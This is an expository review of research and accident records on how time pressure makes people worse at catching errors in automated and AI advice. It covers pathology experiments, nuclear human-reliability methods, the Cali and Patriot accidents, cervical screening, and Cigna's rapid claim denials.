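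In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) set the countdown to the fastest pilot participant's average time per image. When three-quarters of the time had passed, the image and the AI's advice blurred. Experts could still enter an answer after the countdown ended, so it limited their viewing time more than their thinking time.

When the experts worked alone, their average error was 13.6 percentage points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. This difference was barely significant in a test for an increase only (p = 0.045). A test for a change in either direction would have given a p-value of about 0.09. With the AI, the average error was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it, which was not a significant difference. The AI may have reduced the effect of time pressure, but the experiment was too small to show that the countdown did less harm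 with the AI than without it.

### Did the experts rely on the AI more?

Reliance rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under the countdown, and the rise was significant. Rosbach and colleagues later recalculated the figures as 0.48 and 0.54. To keep every score between 0 and 1, they used a variant of the weight of advice:

|final − first| / (|final − first| + |final − advice|)

This variant doesn't account for the direction in which someone moved. Suppose an expert first estimates 40%, the AI's estimate is 60%, and the expert's final estimate is 30%. The expert has moved away from the advice, but the score is 10 / (10 + 30) = 0.25.

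If the countdown made estimates more erratic, the first and final estimates would tend to lie further apart, and the score could rise even if the experts ignored the AI. This is a realistic possibility because unaided estimates did get worse under the countdown. To rule it out, the experimenters could have some experts estimate twice without seeing the AI's advice, then use that advice to calculate the same score.

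Rosbach and colleagues also treated each final estimate as a weighted mixture of the expert's first estimate and the AI's. The expert's weight was 0.57 without the countdown and 0.50 with it, while the AI's was 0.41 without it and 0.48 with it. This shift could also occur if first estimates were more erratic under the countdown, because they would then predict the final ones less well. Rosbach and colleagues don't report testing whether the AI's weight differed significantly between the two conditions.

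Experience was associated with less reliance. Across four experience bands, from under five years to over 15, the reliance score was 0.06 lower with each step up, about the same size as the rise under the countdown. Only two of the experts had less than five years' experience, so the estimate for beginners is uncertain. Less reliance isn't always better, because experienced people may ignore accurate advice, as Rosbach and colleagues point out.

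The experts gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. This suggests that they could often recognise good advice. But some experts would have moved closer to the truth on a second look at an image even without advice, and when the AI was accurate, this would also have moved them closer to its estimate. The true difference in how they treated good and bad advice is therefore probably smaller than the difference between these weights.

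### Why 19 cases are too few

Rosbach and colleagues measured how often the AI misled the experts by counting cases in which an expert's first estimate was on the right side of the 25% threshold, but the AI's estimate and the expert's final estimate were on the wrong side. They found 19 such cases among 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 among 280 without it, or about 7% in each condition.

These equal counts are weak evidence that haste made no difference. By a standard calculation, the true rate under the countdown could be anywhere from about half to nearly twice the rate without it. The uncertainty is probably larger, because this calculation treats every estimate as independent, although 28 people judged the same 20 images.

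The 280 estimates also include many in which the AI couldn't have led the expert to give up a right answer, because its estimate was on the right side of the threshold or the expert's first estimate was already on the wrong side. If the AI were on the wrong side for 4 of the 20 images, for example, the experts would have had at most 56 chances per condition to give up a right answer, and 19 would be at least a third of them. If fewer first answers were right with the countdown than without it, 19 losses would also be a larger share of those right answers with the countdown.

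In these cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe. But individual errors varied greatly, with standard deviations of 20.7 and 17.4 points. A 95% confidence interval for the difference in average error runs from about 4 points smaller with the countdown to 21 points larger.

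A study would need about 82 such cases in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size, which would take roughly 120 experts at the same rate of errors. Even then, a few images on which the AI was badly wrong could dominate the average if experts happened to accept its advice on more of them under the countdown.

The threshold is meaningful for deciding whether to run the DNA test, but it is also a poor measure of how strongly the AI influenced people. If the true share is 20%, a move from 24% to 26% counts as giving up a right answer. But if the true share is 30%, a move from 35% to 70% doesn't count, because all three figures are above the threshold.

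The AI didn't clearly help experts land on the right side of the threshold. Following its advice moved them to the right side 29 times and to the wrong side 38 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet their average error was smaller with the AI, so a laboratory that cares mainly about the decision to test could judge the AI differently from one that cares about the percentage itself.

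### When the AI shares the expert's mistake

The count of 19 leaves out cases in which the expert was already wrong and the AI agreed. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* examines these cases, apparently with data from the same 28 experts. When the AI's estimate was within 15 points of an expert's own mistaken estimate and wrong in the same direction, experts gave it a weight of 0.60 in their final estimate, compared with 0.43 when the two were further apart. Experts were also more confident in their final answers when the AI shared their mistake, at 3.9 on a five-point scale compared with 3.2.

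Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that agrees with what one already believes. Rosbach and colleagues expected the countdown to strengthen this bias but concluded that it weakened it. For each point of disagreement between the AI's estimate and the expert's first estimate, the expert's final estimate stayed 0.65 points away from the AI's without the countdown and 0.56 points away with it.

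However, that change doesn't show that confirmation bias got weaker. Suppose an expert always gives the AI a weight of 0.35, whether it agrees with them or not. Their final estimate will be 0.65 points from the AI's for every point of initial disagreement. If the weight rises to 0.44, that distance falls to 0.56. The result may therefore be the same rise in apparent reliance, measured in another way. A better test would compare the weight given to agreeing advice with the weight given to disagreeing advice, both with and without the countdown.

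The countdown barely affected how confident experts were in the estimates they made with the AI. Average confidence was 3.65 without the countdown and 3.63 with it. If reviewers don't feel less confident when they are rushed, a hospital can't count on them to ask for more time when they need it.

### Rushed decisions and responsibility

In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) tested 36 cadets and officers from the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. Participants played drone operators who had 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without an AI recommendation. Afterwards they rated how responsible they felt for each decision on a scale from −100 to 100.

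The average responsibility rating fell from 73.3 with 15 seconds to 70.8 with 4 seconds. It was 75.2 without AI and 69.1 with AI. Salatino and colleagues see the effect of time pressure as support for the idea that haste leads to overreliance. But the ratings for each time limit combine decisions with and without AI, so people may feel less responsible for a rushed decision even without AI advice.

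Salatino and colleagues report only one effect on whether participants attacked, that of the type of scenario. Participants attacked in 96% of the scenarios where an attack was clearly justified, 2% of those where it clearly wasn't, and 60% of the morally difficult ones. Salatino and colleagues don't report how often participants followed wrong advice, so their results can't show whether participants followed it more often under time pressure. According to their paper, people in Tatasciore and Loft's experiment with uncrewed vehicles detected fewer of the aid's errors when they had less time.

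### From these tools to current models

The advice in these experiments was often bad. The AI failed to recommend the best medicine 40% of the time, misjudged half of the hotel reviews and made substantial errors on many of the tissue images, so participants had good reason to keep checking. People who use a current model for a task it usually gets right have less reason to check, and may accept a larger share of its errors than these participants did.

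Checking is also less worthwhile when errors are harder to see. In the earlier example, checking for the best length of time caught 67% of the errors, or 33% with people waiting. If each error took an average of 20 seconds to find instead of ten, checking for the best length of time would catch only 33%, and with people waiting it wouldn't be worth checking at all. If better models make errors that are harder to see, haste could affect checking more, even though there would be fewer errors to catch.

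Many current tools write a whole document, such as a summary, computer code or a clinical note. The person checking it usually has no answer of their own to compare it with. In that respect, their task is closer to the condition in which people saw the AI's advice with the puzzle, where time pressure most increased agreement with poor advice. But the checker may also have to find one mistake in several pages, so the industrial inspection experiments may be at least as relevant.

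The hotel-review experiment provides the most direct evidence on text written by a language model, because ChatGPT wrote some of the explanations. The results suggest that people need time to benefit from a written explanation. However, ChatGPT only justified the verdicts of a much simpler program, in a few sentences at most. Checking a model's own long answer is a different task, and the experiment doesn't measure how many errors people would miss if they did it in a hurry.

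People may also miss an error however much time they have. Swaroop and colleagues cite a study of clinical annotation by Levy and others, in which people spent more time on items where the AI was wrong but were less accurate on them. If users lack the knowledge to spot most of a model's remaining errors, longer deadlines will help little, and hurried and unhurried users may perform almost equally in an experiment because both groups miss nearly all the errors.

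Studying rare errors also requires very large experiments, as the face-matching results showed. Researchers can run much smaller experiments by planting errors, but participants who keep finding planted errors learn to expect them, so they will probably catch more than they would at work.

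## Engineers' estimates of error when time is short

Nuclear engineers also have to estimate the rates of errors that are too rare to measure easily. For example, they may need to know how often operators would fail to start a pump in an emergency that has never happened. They use human reliability analysis, a group of methods that chemical, rail and offshore engineers also use. The result is a human error probability, the expected number of failures at a defined task divided by the number of opportunities to fail.

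Engineers want a numerical estimate of human error so that they can combine it with the failure rates of equipment. Suppose an automatic cooling system fails in 1 emergency in 1,000, and the operators who should then start a backup pump fail to do so 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, the plant loses cooling in 1 emergency in 100,000. If a shortage of time raises the operators' failure rate to 1 in 10, the plant loses cooling ten times as often, which might justify an automatic backup pump.

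The estimates come partly from old records of how people performed tasks, partly from experiments and simulators, and largely from expert judgement. In the 1960s Alan Swain and his colleagues at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, collected error rates to support the assembly of nuclear weapons. In the early 1980s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sponsored studies of expert judgement as another source of estimates. The experts' judgements were consistent, but there were too few records of actual errors to check whether they predicted real error rates.

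### HEART: a multiplier for haste

Jerry Williams first proposed the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) in 1985. An analyst chooses one of nine general types of task, each with a base rate of error, and then looks for conditions that make errors more likely. HEART has 38 of these, each with a maximum multiplier. The analyst judges how far each condition applies, as a proportion between 0 and 1, and calculates:

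error probability = base rate × [(multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1]

If several conditions apply, the analyst multiplies by another square bracket for each.

One condition is a shortage of time to detect and correct errors, which has a maximum multiplier of 11. In a list that UKOPA (2007), an association of British pipeline operators, presented to its members, only unfamiliarity with the task has a larger one, at 17. With a base rate of 0.02 and a time shortage that is 40% present, the error probability is:

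0.02 × [(11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1] = 0.10

The result depends heavily on the analyst's judgement of the proportion. At 20% it would be 0.06, and at 60% it would be 0.14.

Analysts can also count haste twice. HEART's base rate of 0.02 already includes some haste, because it is for a routine, well-practised task that people do rapidly. The 0.09 base rate is for a simple task that people do rapidly or with little attention. An analyst who starts from 0.09 and then adds a 40% time shortage gets 0.45. Stress has its own multiplier, so an analyst who also applies it to a rushed person may be counting part of the same effect again.

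Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, checked the multipliers against later research. They went through about 25,000 papers and other sources and found 180 they could use. These had at least ten people per experimental condition, participants who resembled the working population, and counts of errors rather than reaction times. Bell and Williams kept the multipliers for 32 of HEART's 38 conditions, including time shortage. They put the multiplier for time shortage at about 11, compared with 1.4 for boredom.

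This is weaker support than it may seem. Bell and Williams kept a multiplier if new evidence supported it or if they found no new evidence against it, and they don't describe the studies behind the figure of 11. They also chose each multiplier as a worst-case estimate. An independent review would be more convincing, since Williams invented HEART and his company helped pay for this one.

The figure of 11 also fits poorly with the inspection experiments. At double speed, the IBM inspectors missed only 1.3 times as many faulty chips as usual. To get that result from HEART, an analyst would have to judge that the time shortage was only 3% present. At 40%, the formula would multiply the inspectors' usual miss rate of 23.2% by five, giving an impossible 116%. Large multipliers make sense only for tasks that people seldom fail, which often excludes checking.

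### THERP: minutes to diagnose a problem

The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) grew out of Swain's work at Sandia. Swain and Guttmann (1980) described it in a draft of their *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. The final version, published in 1983, includes a curve for the estimated chance that a control-room crew has still not diagnosed an emergency after a given time. The chance is 10% after 10 minutes, 1% after 20, 0.1% after 30 and 0.01% after an hour. The uncertainty is large, with a range of 0.1% to 10% at 20 minutes.

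For the first half-hour, the curve nearly matches the random-search law with an average search time of 4.3 minutes. After that it falls more slowly. Under the law, one crew in a million would still have no diagnosis after an hour, while the handbook's figure is 1 in 10,000. Even so, the curve is probably too optimistic for checking finished work. A control-room crew keeps getting new alarms and readings that can correct a mistaken idea, but a chip or a document stays the same. The IBM inspectors also missed many faults even with extra time.

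THERP also estimates how often a person checking someone else's routine work will miss an error. The estimate is 10% with a written checklist, 20% without one, and 1% if the checker takes an active part, for instance by making measurements. These values don't vary with the time available, so an analyst can't use them to estimate how a deadline affects checking.

They also assume that the checker works independently. When one person's error makes the next person's more likely, analysts raise the checker's miss rate, N, with one of several formulas. For moderate and high dependence these are:

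moderate: (1 + 6N) / 7

high: (1 + N) / 2

Skitka's study of students with a cockpit aid allows a rough comparison. Students without the aid missed 3% of the events that the aid would have failed to announce. With N at 3%, the formulas give a miss rate of 17% for moderate dependence and 52% for high dependence. Students with the aid missed 41%. Swain and Guttmann designed the formulas for people, not machines, but on this evidence an analyst who treated a person and an automated aid as independent would greatly underestimate the miss rate.

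### SPAR-H: five levels of available time

The NRC also uses a simpler method from Idaho National Laboratory, called SPAR-H. It starts with a 1% chance of a wrong diagnosis and a 0.1% chance of a wrong action, which analysts adjust for eight factors. One factor is available time. For diagnosis, its levels are:

| Time available | Multiplier | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Too little | – | 100% |
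| Barely enough (about two-thirds of the average need) | 10 | 10% |
| Enough | 1 | 1% |
| Extra (up to twice the need, and over 30 minutes) | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| Ample (more than twice the need, and over 30 minutes) | 0.01 | 0.01% |

An analyst who calls the time "enough" instead of "barely enough" lowers the estimate tenfold. Boring and Blackman wrote *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* because the method's documents did not clearly explain where the multipliers came from. The last four probabilities in the table are the same as THERP's for 10, 20, 30 and 60 minutes, which suggests a common origin. If so, agreement between the two methods is not independent evidence that either is right.

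### IDHEAS-ECA: time needed against time available

A newer method, in NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022), separates running out of time from making a mistake. If Pt is the chance of running out of time and Pc is the chance of a mistake when there is enough time, the chance of failure is:

P = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

To find Pt, the analyst estimates how much the time needed varies between crews and calculates how often it would exceed the time available. The experimenters who set time limits for clinical questions used the same reasoning.

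Suppose a task takes 10 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 3 minutes. If the times follow a normal curve and crews have 15 minutes, the limit is 5/3 standard deviations above the average, and about 5% of crews will run out of time. With 12 minutes, about 25% will. The NRC recommends a lognormal curve, which has a longer tail on the slow side, because a few crews often take much longer than the rest. The last column of the table shows the results if the time available is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes.

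| Average time available | Normal curve | Lognormal curve | Normal curve, uncertain time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 25% | 22% | 29% |
| 15 minutes | 5% | 6% | 8% |

The shape of the curve makes little difference here, but it matters a great deal when failures are rare. In one of NRC's examples, crews typically need 20 minutes and have 30. The estimated chance of running out of time is 0.013% if the available time is fixed at 30 minutes, and 0.29% if it varies along a lognormal curve. The estimate is 2.5% if the available time varies along a Weibull curve, another common choice, with the same midpoint and 95th percentile. Analysts seldom have enough data to know which curve is right.

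IDHEAS-ECA and SPAR-H can also give very different estimates. If crews need 10 minutes on average and have only 6.7, SPAR-H gives a 10% chance of a wrong diagnosis, while the normal curve used in IDHEAS-ECA implies that 87% of crews would run out of time. The estimates differ mainly because Pt describes crews working at their normal pace, whereas real crews speed up when they have to.

### The cost of rushing

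IDHEAS-ECA counts mistakes due to rushing in Pc. Analysts start with a base probability for each stage of a task and increase it with weights. A feeling of urgency has a weight of 2 for detecting a problem, 1.15 for deciding what to do and 3 for carrying out the action. If people rush so much that they stop checking their own work, the weight for detection is 10. The amounts by which the weights exceed 1 add up, so for detection, urgency and the lack of checking together multiply the base probability by 1 + 1 + 9 = 11, which happens to be HEART's maximum.

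The NRC's base probability of failure is 5% for a checker who has to search for errors without an alarm or instruction pointing to them. Urgency raises it to 10%. If the checker also no longer double-checks, the probability rises to 55%.

An analyst who ignores the time a checker saves by not looking twice will count the harm of rushing but not its benefit. With 12 minutes available and a 25% chance of running out of time, a checker who feels rushed but still looks twice fails 33% of the time. If skipping the second look saves 3 minutes, she will run out of time on only 5% of occasions, but her overall failure rate will be 57%. On these figures, she should keep looking twice and leave some checks unfinished, which is safe only if someone holds back the unfinished items.

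NRC staff based many of the weights on measured error rates, but filled gaps with interpolation and judgement. They trusted records from nuclear plants most and laboratory experiments with students least. Where studies showed that a condition did harm but gave no usable error rate, the staff entered 1.1 or 1.2 as a placeholder. The weight for the effect of urgency on coordination between teams is 1.1, so it may be a placeholder rather than a measured effect.

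Analysts could also disagree about which weight applies. Under staffing, the lack of a colleague to check one's work has a weight of 1.1. Under work processes, a lack of peer-checking or supervision has a weight of 10 for detection. An analyst could reasonably classify a checker who works alone under either heading. With a base probability of 5%, the result would be 5.5% under staffing or 50% under work processes.

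### How the estimates compare with simulator crews

Two large studies compared predictions from these methods with the performance of crews in simulators. In the first, an international study, 14 crews worked in a simulator at Halden, Norway, and teams of analysts predicted how the crews would handle emergencies such as a burst steam-generator tube. In a later American study, several teams applied the same method so that researchers could separate differences between methods from differences between analysts.

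The NRC concludes from such studies that much of the disagreement arises before analysts calculate anything, when they describe the task and what makes it difficult. It found this with every method, and it cites poor guidance for that stage as one of its main reasons for developing IDHEAS. It had also designed an earlier version of IDHEAS, for reactors operating at power, to reduce differences between analysts.

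Bell and Williams are more positive about HEART. They cite validation studies, including the international one, as evidence that its quick estimates broadly correlate with known data and give insights equivalent to those from more complicated methods. Both views can be right, because estimates that are all ten times too low can still correlate strongly with the data if harder tasks get higher estimates.

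Simulator studies are too small to test the low error probabilities that engineers often use. If all 14 crews in a study succeed at a task, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19%, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 runs without a failure. Even ranking tasks is difficult with so few crews, because if crews fail a task 10% of the time, there is a 23% chance that none of the 14 will fail it. Engineers' estimates are therefore more useful for ranking hazards than for predicting rates, and simulators can confirm the ranking mainly for tasks that crews fail often.

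### Applying the estimates to checking AI output

Engineers developed most of these methods for trained crews who follow written procedures, not for people who check an AI model's answers. None of them directly estimates whether haste makes people more likely to follow an aid. An analyst could try to represent a wrong answer from an AI as misleading information. For misleading information, IDHEAS-ECA has a base failure probability of 30% for understanding a situation and another 30% for deciding what to do. Together these give a 51% probability of failure, or 74% with the weights for urgency.

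Skitka's students followed 65% of the aid's wrong instructions, so 51% is at least plausible. But NRC's figures cover misleading information in general, and a fluent written explanation might mislead people more or less than a faulty gauge does.

Taken as a ranking, NRC's figures suggest that lacking a prompt may hinder a checker more than a deadline does. When conditions are good and an alarm or a clear procedure prompts someone to notice a problem, the base probability of missing it is 0.01%. When the person has to search without a prompt, it is 5%, or 500 times as high. Urgency and skipped self-checks together raise the probability only 11-fold. Someone reading an AI model's report usually has no prompt at the place where it is wrong.

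Poor training and an unclear division of work also have high weights. Failing to teach people how their sources of information can go wrong has a weight of 14 for detection, more than skipping self-checks. Not making clear which tasks belong to the person and which to the automation has a weight of 9 for carrying out actions. An organisation that introduces an AI tool in a hurry could easily make both mistakes.

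An organisation would do better to measure how much haste affects its own checkers. People who check routine work usually miss enough errors for this to be practical. If hurrying raises the miss rate from 20% to 30%, an experiment would need about 290 faulty items at each pace to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 5% of outputs are faulty, the checkers would have to inspect about 5,900 outputs at each pace.

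## Accident reports and workplace records

Most of what is known about rushed checking at work comes from accident reports, which reconstruct single cases, sometimes second by second, and from employers' logs of how many items reviewers get through. These records show that people do pass faulty output when time is short, and they often show how it happens. They are much weaker evidence of how often it happens or whether haste caused it.

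Accident files can't show how much haste raises the risk of an accident, because they leave out the hurried flights that landed safely. Suppose 60% of accidents happened on hurried flights. If 60% of all flights are hurried, haste makes no difference to the risk. If only 20% are, a hurried flight is six times as likely as an unhurried one to end in an accident. The role of haste is clearest where investigators can rule out tiredness, missing information or a lack of authority to stop.

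### American Airlines Flight 965

On 20 December 1995, a Boeing 757 with 163 people on board left Miami for Cali, Colombia, about two hours late. The captain asked the first officer to keep the speed up during the descent, apparently because the delay was cutting into the flight attendants' required rest. The *Cali Accident Report* (1996), by Colombia's aviation authority, Aeronautica Civil, reconstructs what followed from the flight recorders and the flight computer's memory.

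Before any change of plan, the captain made the mistake of telling the computer to fly direct to Cali. This removed the points in between from the display, including Tulua, the radio beacon where the approach began. The controller then asked whether the crew could land on runway 19, which they could reach straight from the north, instead of runway 01, which they had programmed.

| Time after the offer | Event |
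|---|---|
| 0:07 | The pilots begin a four-second exchange and agree to accept, though they will "have to scramble to get down" |
| 0:39 | The captain asks if they have time to get out the approach chart |
| 0:58 | The captain asks the controller if they can fly direct to Rozo, a beacon near the runway |
| Between 0:29 and 1:28 | The aircraft begins to turn left, off its course |
| 2:18 | The first officer asks where they are |
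| 2:59 | The pilots can't agree which beacon to head for |
| 4:25 | The captain suggests flying direct to Rozo |
| 4:44 | The ground proximity warning sounds |
| 4:57 | The cockpit recording ends |

The chart labelled Rozo with the letter R. One of the pilots typed R into the computer, which listed 12 beacons with that letter, nearest first. He chose the top one, Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, about 130 miles away. Rozo wasn't on the list because the computer stored it only under its full name. The aircraft turned towards Romeo and kept descending in the dark.

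The pilots could have seen the mistake on the screen. When investigators typed R in a simulator, the screen showed a dashed line running off the map to the east-northeast, and the aircraft turned only after they confirmed the entry. American Airlines required its pilots to verify the coordinates and get the other pilot's approval before confirming. Aeronautica Civil concluded that the crew skipped both steps mainly because of "self-induced" pressure to land without enough time to prepare.

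The pilots noticed within about two minutes of the turn that something was wrong, but they didn't work out what. They spent much of the remaining time looking for Tulua on the computer, although Tulua was by then behind them. They then turned right, back towards the runway, but a mountain ridge was in the way. When the warning sounded, the first officer applied full power, but neither pilot retracted the speedbrakes, the wing panels they had raised to descend faster. The aircraft hit trees at the top of the ridge, which it might have cleared with the speedbrakes in, and only four people survived.

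Fatigue doesn't seem to explain the crash. Both pilots had been on duty for six hours after five days off, and investigators found no sign of impairment. However, the captain had got up at about five in the morning, so he may have been awake for more than 16 hours. The pilots also had the authority to refuse the new runway or abandon the approach at any point.

The pilots did have poor information. The chart and the computer used different names for the same beacon, the chart didn't show the mountains graphically, and the controller had no radar. An unhurried crew might well have typed R too, but would have had more time to look at the dashed line. The mismatched names therefore largely explain the wrong entry, while haste best explains why neither pilot caught it. This is a judgement about one flight, though, and Aeronautica Civil thought it likely that both pilots had accepted similar last-minute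 offers before and landed without trouble.

The crew's trust in the computer also delayed their recovery. They had learned in training that it either worked or failed completely, so when its display confused them, they kept querying it instead of turning to their charts. The computer did what they told it to do, so they had not followed wrong advice in the usual sense. According to *Boeing 757-223*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the crash, the accident led to a requirement for transport aircraft to carry terrain awareness and warning systems.

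### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, whose findings were published in 2004, found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

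The crew queried the aircraft's identification system, which should have replied automatically that the aircraft was friendly, but they got no answer, probably because the system had failed. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The crew's training had concentrated on recognising threats in general, with little attention to false alarms.

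According to the board, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had held their fire, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. More time would therefore have helped by giving the crew new evidence. Thinking harder about the evidence they already had might not have helped, since almost all of it was misleading. The deadline was also better justified than the one at Cali, because the crew could have died waiting if the computer had been right, and the rules allowed them to fire in self-defence.

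On 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. The designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If the system had mistaken 1 flight in 1,000 for a missile, its operators would have faced about 41 false alarms and nine real missiles.

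An operator who knew these numbers would have had good reason to doubt any single alarm, even with only a minute to decide. The inquiries show that a crew can have formal authority to overrule a machine but almost nothing to base a different decision on. They don't separate the short time's contribution to the failure from that of training, missing equipment and the computer's rules.

### Reports from hurried pilots

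Pilots can also report their own mistakes, and these reports provide many more cases than accident investigations do. McElhatton and Drew (1993), in *'Hurry-up' Syndrome Identified as a Causal Factor In Aviation Safety Incidents*, searched NASA's collection of such reports for words like "hurry", "rush" and "late". They found 1,142 reports, about 3% of the full records, and analysed 125 from airline and commuter flights with at least two pilots.

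In 63% of the 125 reports, the error began before the aircraft left the gate, and in another 27% it began while the aircraft was taxiing out. A third of the incidents took place during takeoff, although few of the errors began then. A wrong entry at the gate can therefore go unnoticed until the crew has little time left to fix it.

McElhatton and Drew suggest that errors before departure are easier to miss because the work has no fixed order. Pilots may be dealing with fuel, weather, paperwork and repairs at the same time, often in different places. During takeoff, by contrast, each step normally prompts the next. A lack of prompts also had a large effect in the nuclear engineers' estimates.

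Reports could mention several contributing factors. High workload was a factor in 80% of the reports, a mental or emotional inclination to hurry in 64% and a delay in 55%. Pressure from gate agents or ground crew was a factor in 25%, but pressure from a supervisor was a factor in only one report. So crews were often hurrying when no superior had told them to, as at Cali. But pilots may have been reluctant to name their bosses, even in a confidential report.

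In McElhatton and Drew's terms, about 60% of the errors were errors of commission (tasks that pilots did wrongly) and 38% were errors of omission (tasks they left undone). Both terms apply whether or not automation was involved, so the figures don't show how often hurried pilots followed a machine's wrong advice or missed a problem that it failed to announce.

The sample can't show how much haste increases risk, because every report in it involves haste. The 3% isn't the share of incidents that haste causes, since some hurried pilots don't use those words and others mention being late when it made no difference. If pilots hurry more at the gate than in the air, most errors will begin at the gate even if haste is no more dangerous there. Pilots also can't report errors they never discovered, so the reports probably include too few of the errors that were hardest to notice.

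McElhatton and Drew guess that a pilot might have a 50% chance of noticing an error in each minute until it is noticed. This is the random-search law with an average search time of about 87 seconds. At that rate, a crew with five minutes would miss only 3% of its errors. That is hard to reconcile with Cali, where the crew had nearly five minutes and never worked out what the computer had done.

NASA (2024) published a jet first officer's account of a last-minute runway change. The crew hurried to enter and verify the approach, became overloaded and ended up with the aircraft in what NASA calls an undesirable state. The case resembles Cali and shows that the pattern recurs, but it doesn't show how many crews handle the same change without difficulty.

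### Computer-guided cervical screening

In cervical screening, laboratory workers called cytotechnologists examine slides under a microscope for abnormal cells. US rules limit each worker to 100 slides a day, spread over at least eight hours, so someone who reads 100 slides in eight hours has an average of 4.8 minutes for each. Cervical screening is unusual because regulators have had to decide how the slide limit should change when a computer helps.

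In computer-guided screening, a machine first scans the slide and picks out the areas most likely to contain abnormal cells. The ThinPrep Imaging System, for example, shows the technologist 22 fields of view. If any of them looks suspicious, she examines the whole slide; otherwise, she can pass it without examining the rest.

In 2010 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told laboratories how to count slides toward a technologist's daily limit, which remained 100. A slide counts as half if she looks only at the fields the computer selected, as one if she examines the whole slide without the computer's help, and as one and a half if she does both. The number of slides she can review in a day therefore depends on how often she examines the whole slide.

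| Slides that get a full review as well | Most slides in an eight-hour day | Time per slide |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 2.4 minutes |
| 20% | 143 | 3.4 minutes |
| 50% | 100 | 4.8 minutes |

This way of counting gives technologists an incentive to trust the machine. A slide counts three times as much toward the daily limit if the technologist examines all of it, so a laboratory can process more slides if its staff find fewer reasons to look beyond the fields the computer selected. Hurried staff could stay within the legal limit while skipping the full examination, which is the part of the check that doesn't depend on the computer's selection.

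Tarik Elsheikh and colleagues published evidence of harm the same year in *Increasing cytotechnologist workload above 100 slides per day using the ThinPrep imaging system leads to significant reductions in screening accuracy*. A task force of the American Society of Cytopathology later judged the FDA's limits extremely high. It recommended that technologists average fewer than 70 slides a day and screen for no more than seven hours a day. Seventy slides in seven hours would allow six minutes per slide, two and a half times the shortest average in the table.

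The task force also recommended a full review of at least 15% of computer-guided slides, or twice the laboratory's rate of abnormal results if that is higher. Without a full review, even a technologist who spends ten minutes on the 22 fields will miss abnormal cells that lie outside them.

A daily slide count does not distinguish haste from fatigue. Someone who screens 140 slides in seven hours is working twice as fast as someone who screens 70 in the same time. Someone who screens 140 in 14 hours is working at the slower pace but getting tired. The task force's limits on slides and hours address these problems separately. Technologists have the authority to decide on a full review themselves, although a laboratory that monitors their output may discourage it.

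As in factory inspection, a fall in the number of abnormal slides staff report doesn't show whether they are missing more of them. To find out, a laboratory has to re-examine a sample of the slides they passed.

### Insurance claims at 1.2 seconds each

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer system called PxDx checked whether Cigna would pay for the treatment on each claim given the patient's diagnosis. If not, the system sent the claim to a doctor to reject. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that doctors signed off 50 claims in about ten seconds, without opening the patients' files.

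Cigna replied that ProPublica's account was biased and incomplete. It described PxDx as a simple way to speed up payment for common, low-cost tests and procedures. It also said the reviews took place after patients had been treated, so the system didn't deny anyone care. A rejected claim can still leave a patient with a bill.

Customers sued Cigna in California in July 2023, arguing that their insurance entitled them to a real medical review. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed part of the lawsuit and allowed the rest to proceed. The judge ruled only on whether the case could go forward, not on how the doctors reviewed claims or whether the rejections were wrong.

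The 1.2 seconds is an average over batches, so it does not show how long a doctor looked at each claim. But 300,000 claims at that rate amount to only 100 hours of work. If ProPublica's account is accurate, the doctors hardly checked the claims at all and spent the few seconds signing. An extra minute per claim would have helped them catch the computer's mistakes only if they had used it to open the file.

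Tiredness would add little to this explanation. The doctors had formal authority to overrule the computer, but they appear to have lacked information, because the process didn't require them to read the file that could have shown an error. Even with no queue, they had little reason to check carefully, because the patient would pay for a wrong rejection and they had little to lose.

ProPublica's figures don't show how many of the rejections were mistaken. If the computer applied a clear rule correctly, a doctor might have little to add on most claims. Counting appeals wouldn't give the number of mistakes either, because a patient may not realise that a rejection is wrong, or may find it easier to pay. Someone would have to review a random sample of rejected claims in full to estimate it.

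### Twice as much code to review

Software companies keep detailed records of who reviews what. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague can comment on, approve or reject before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

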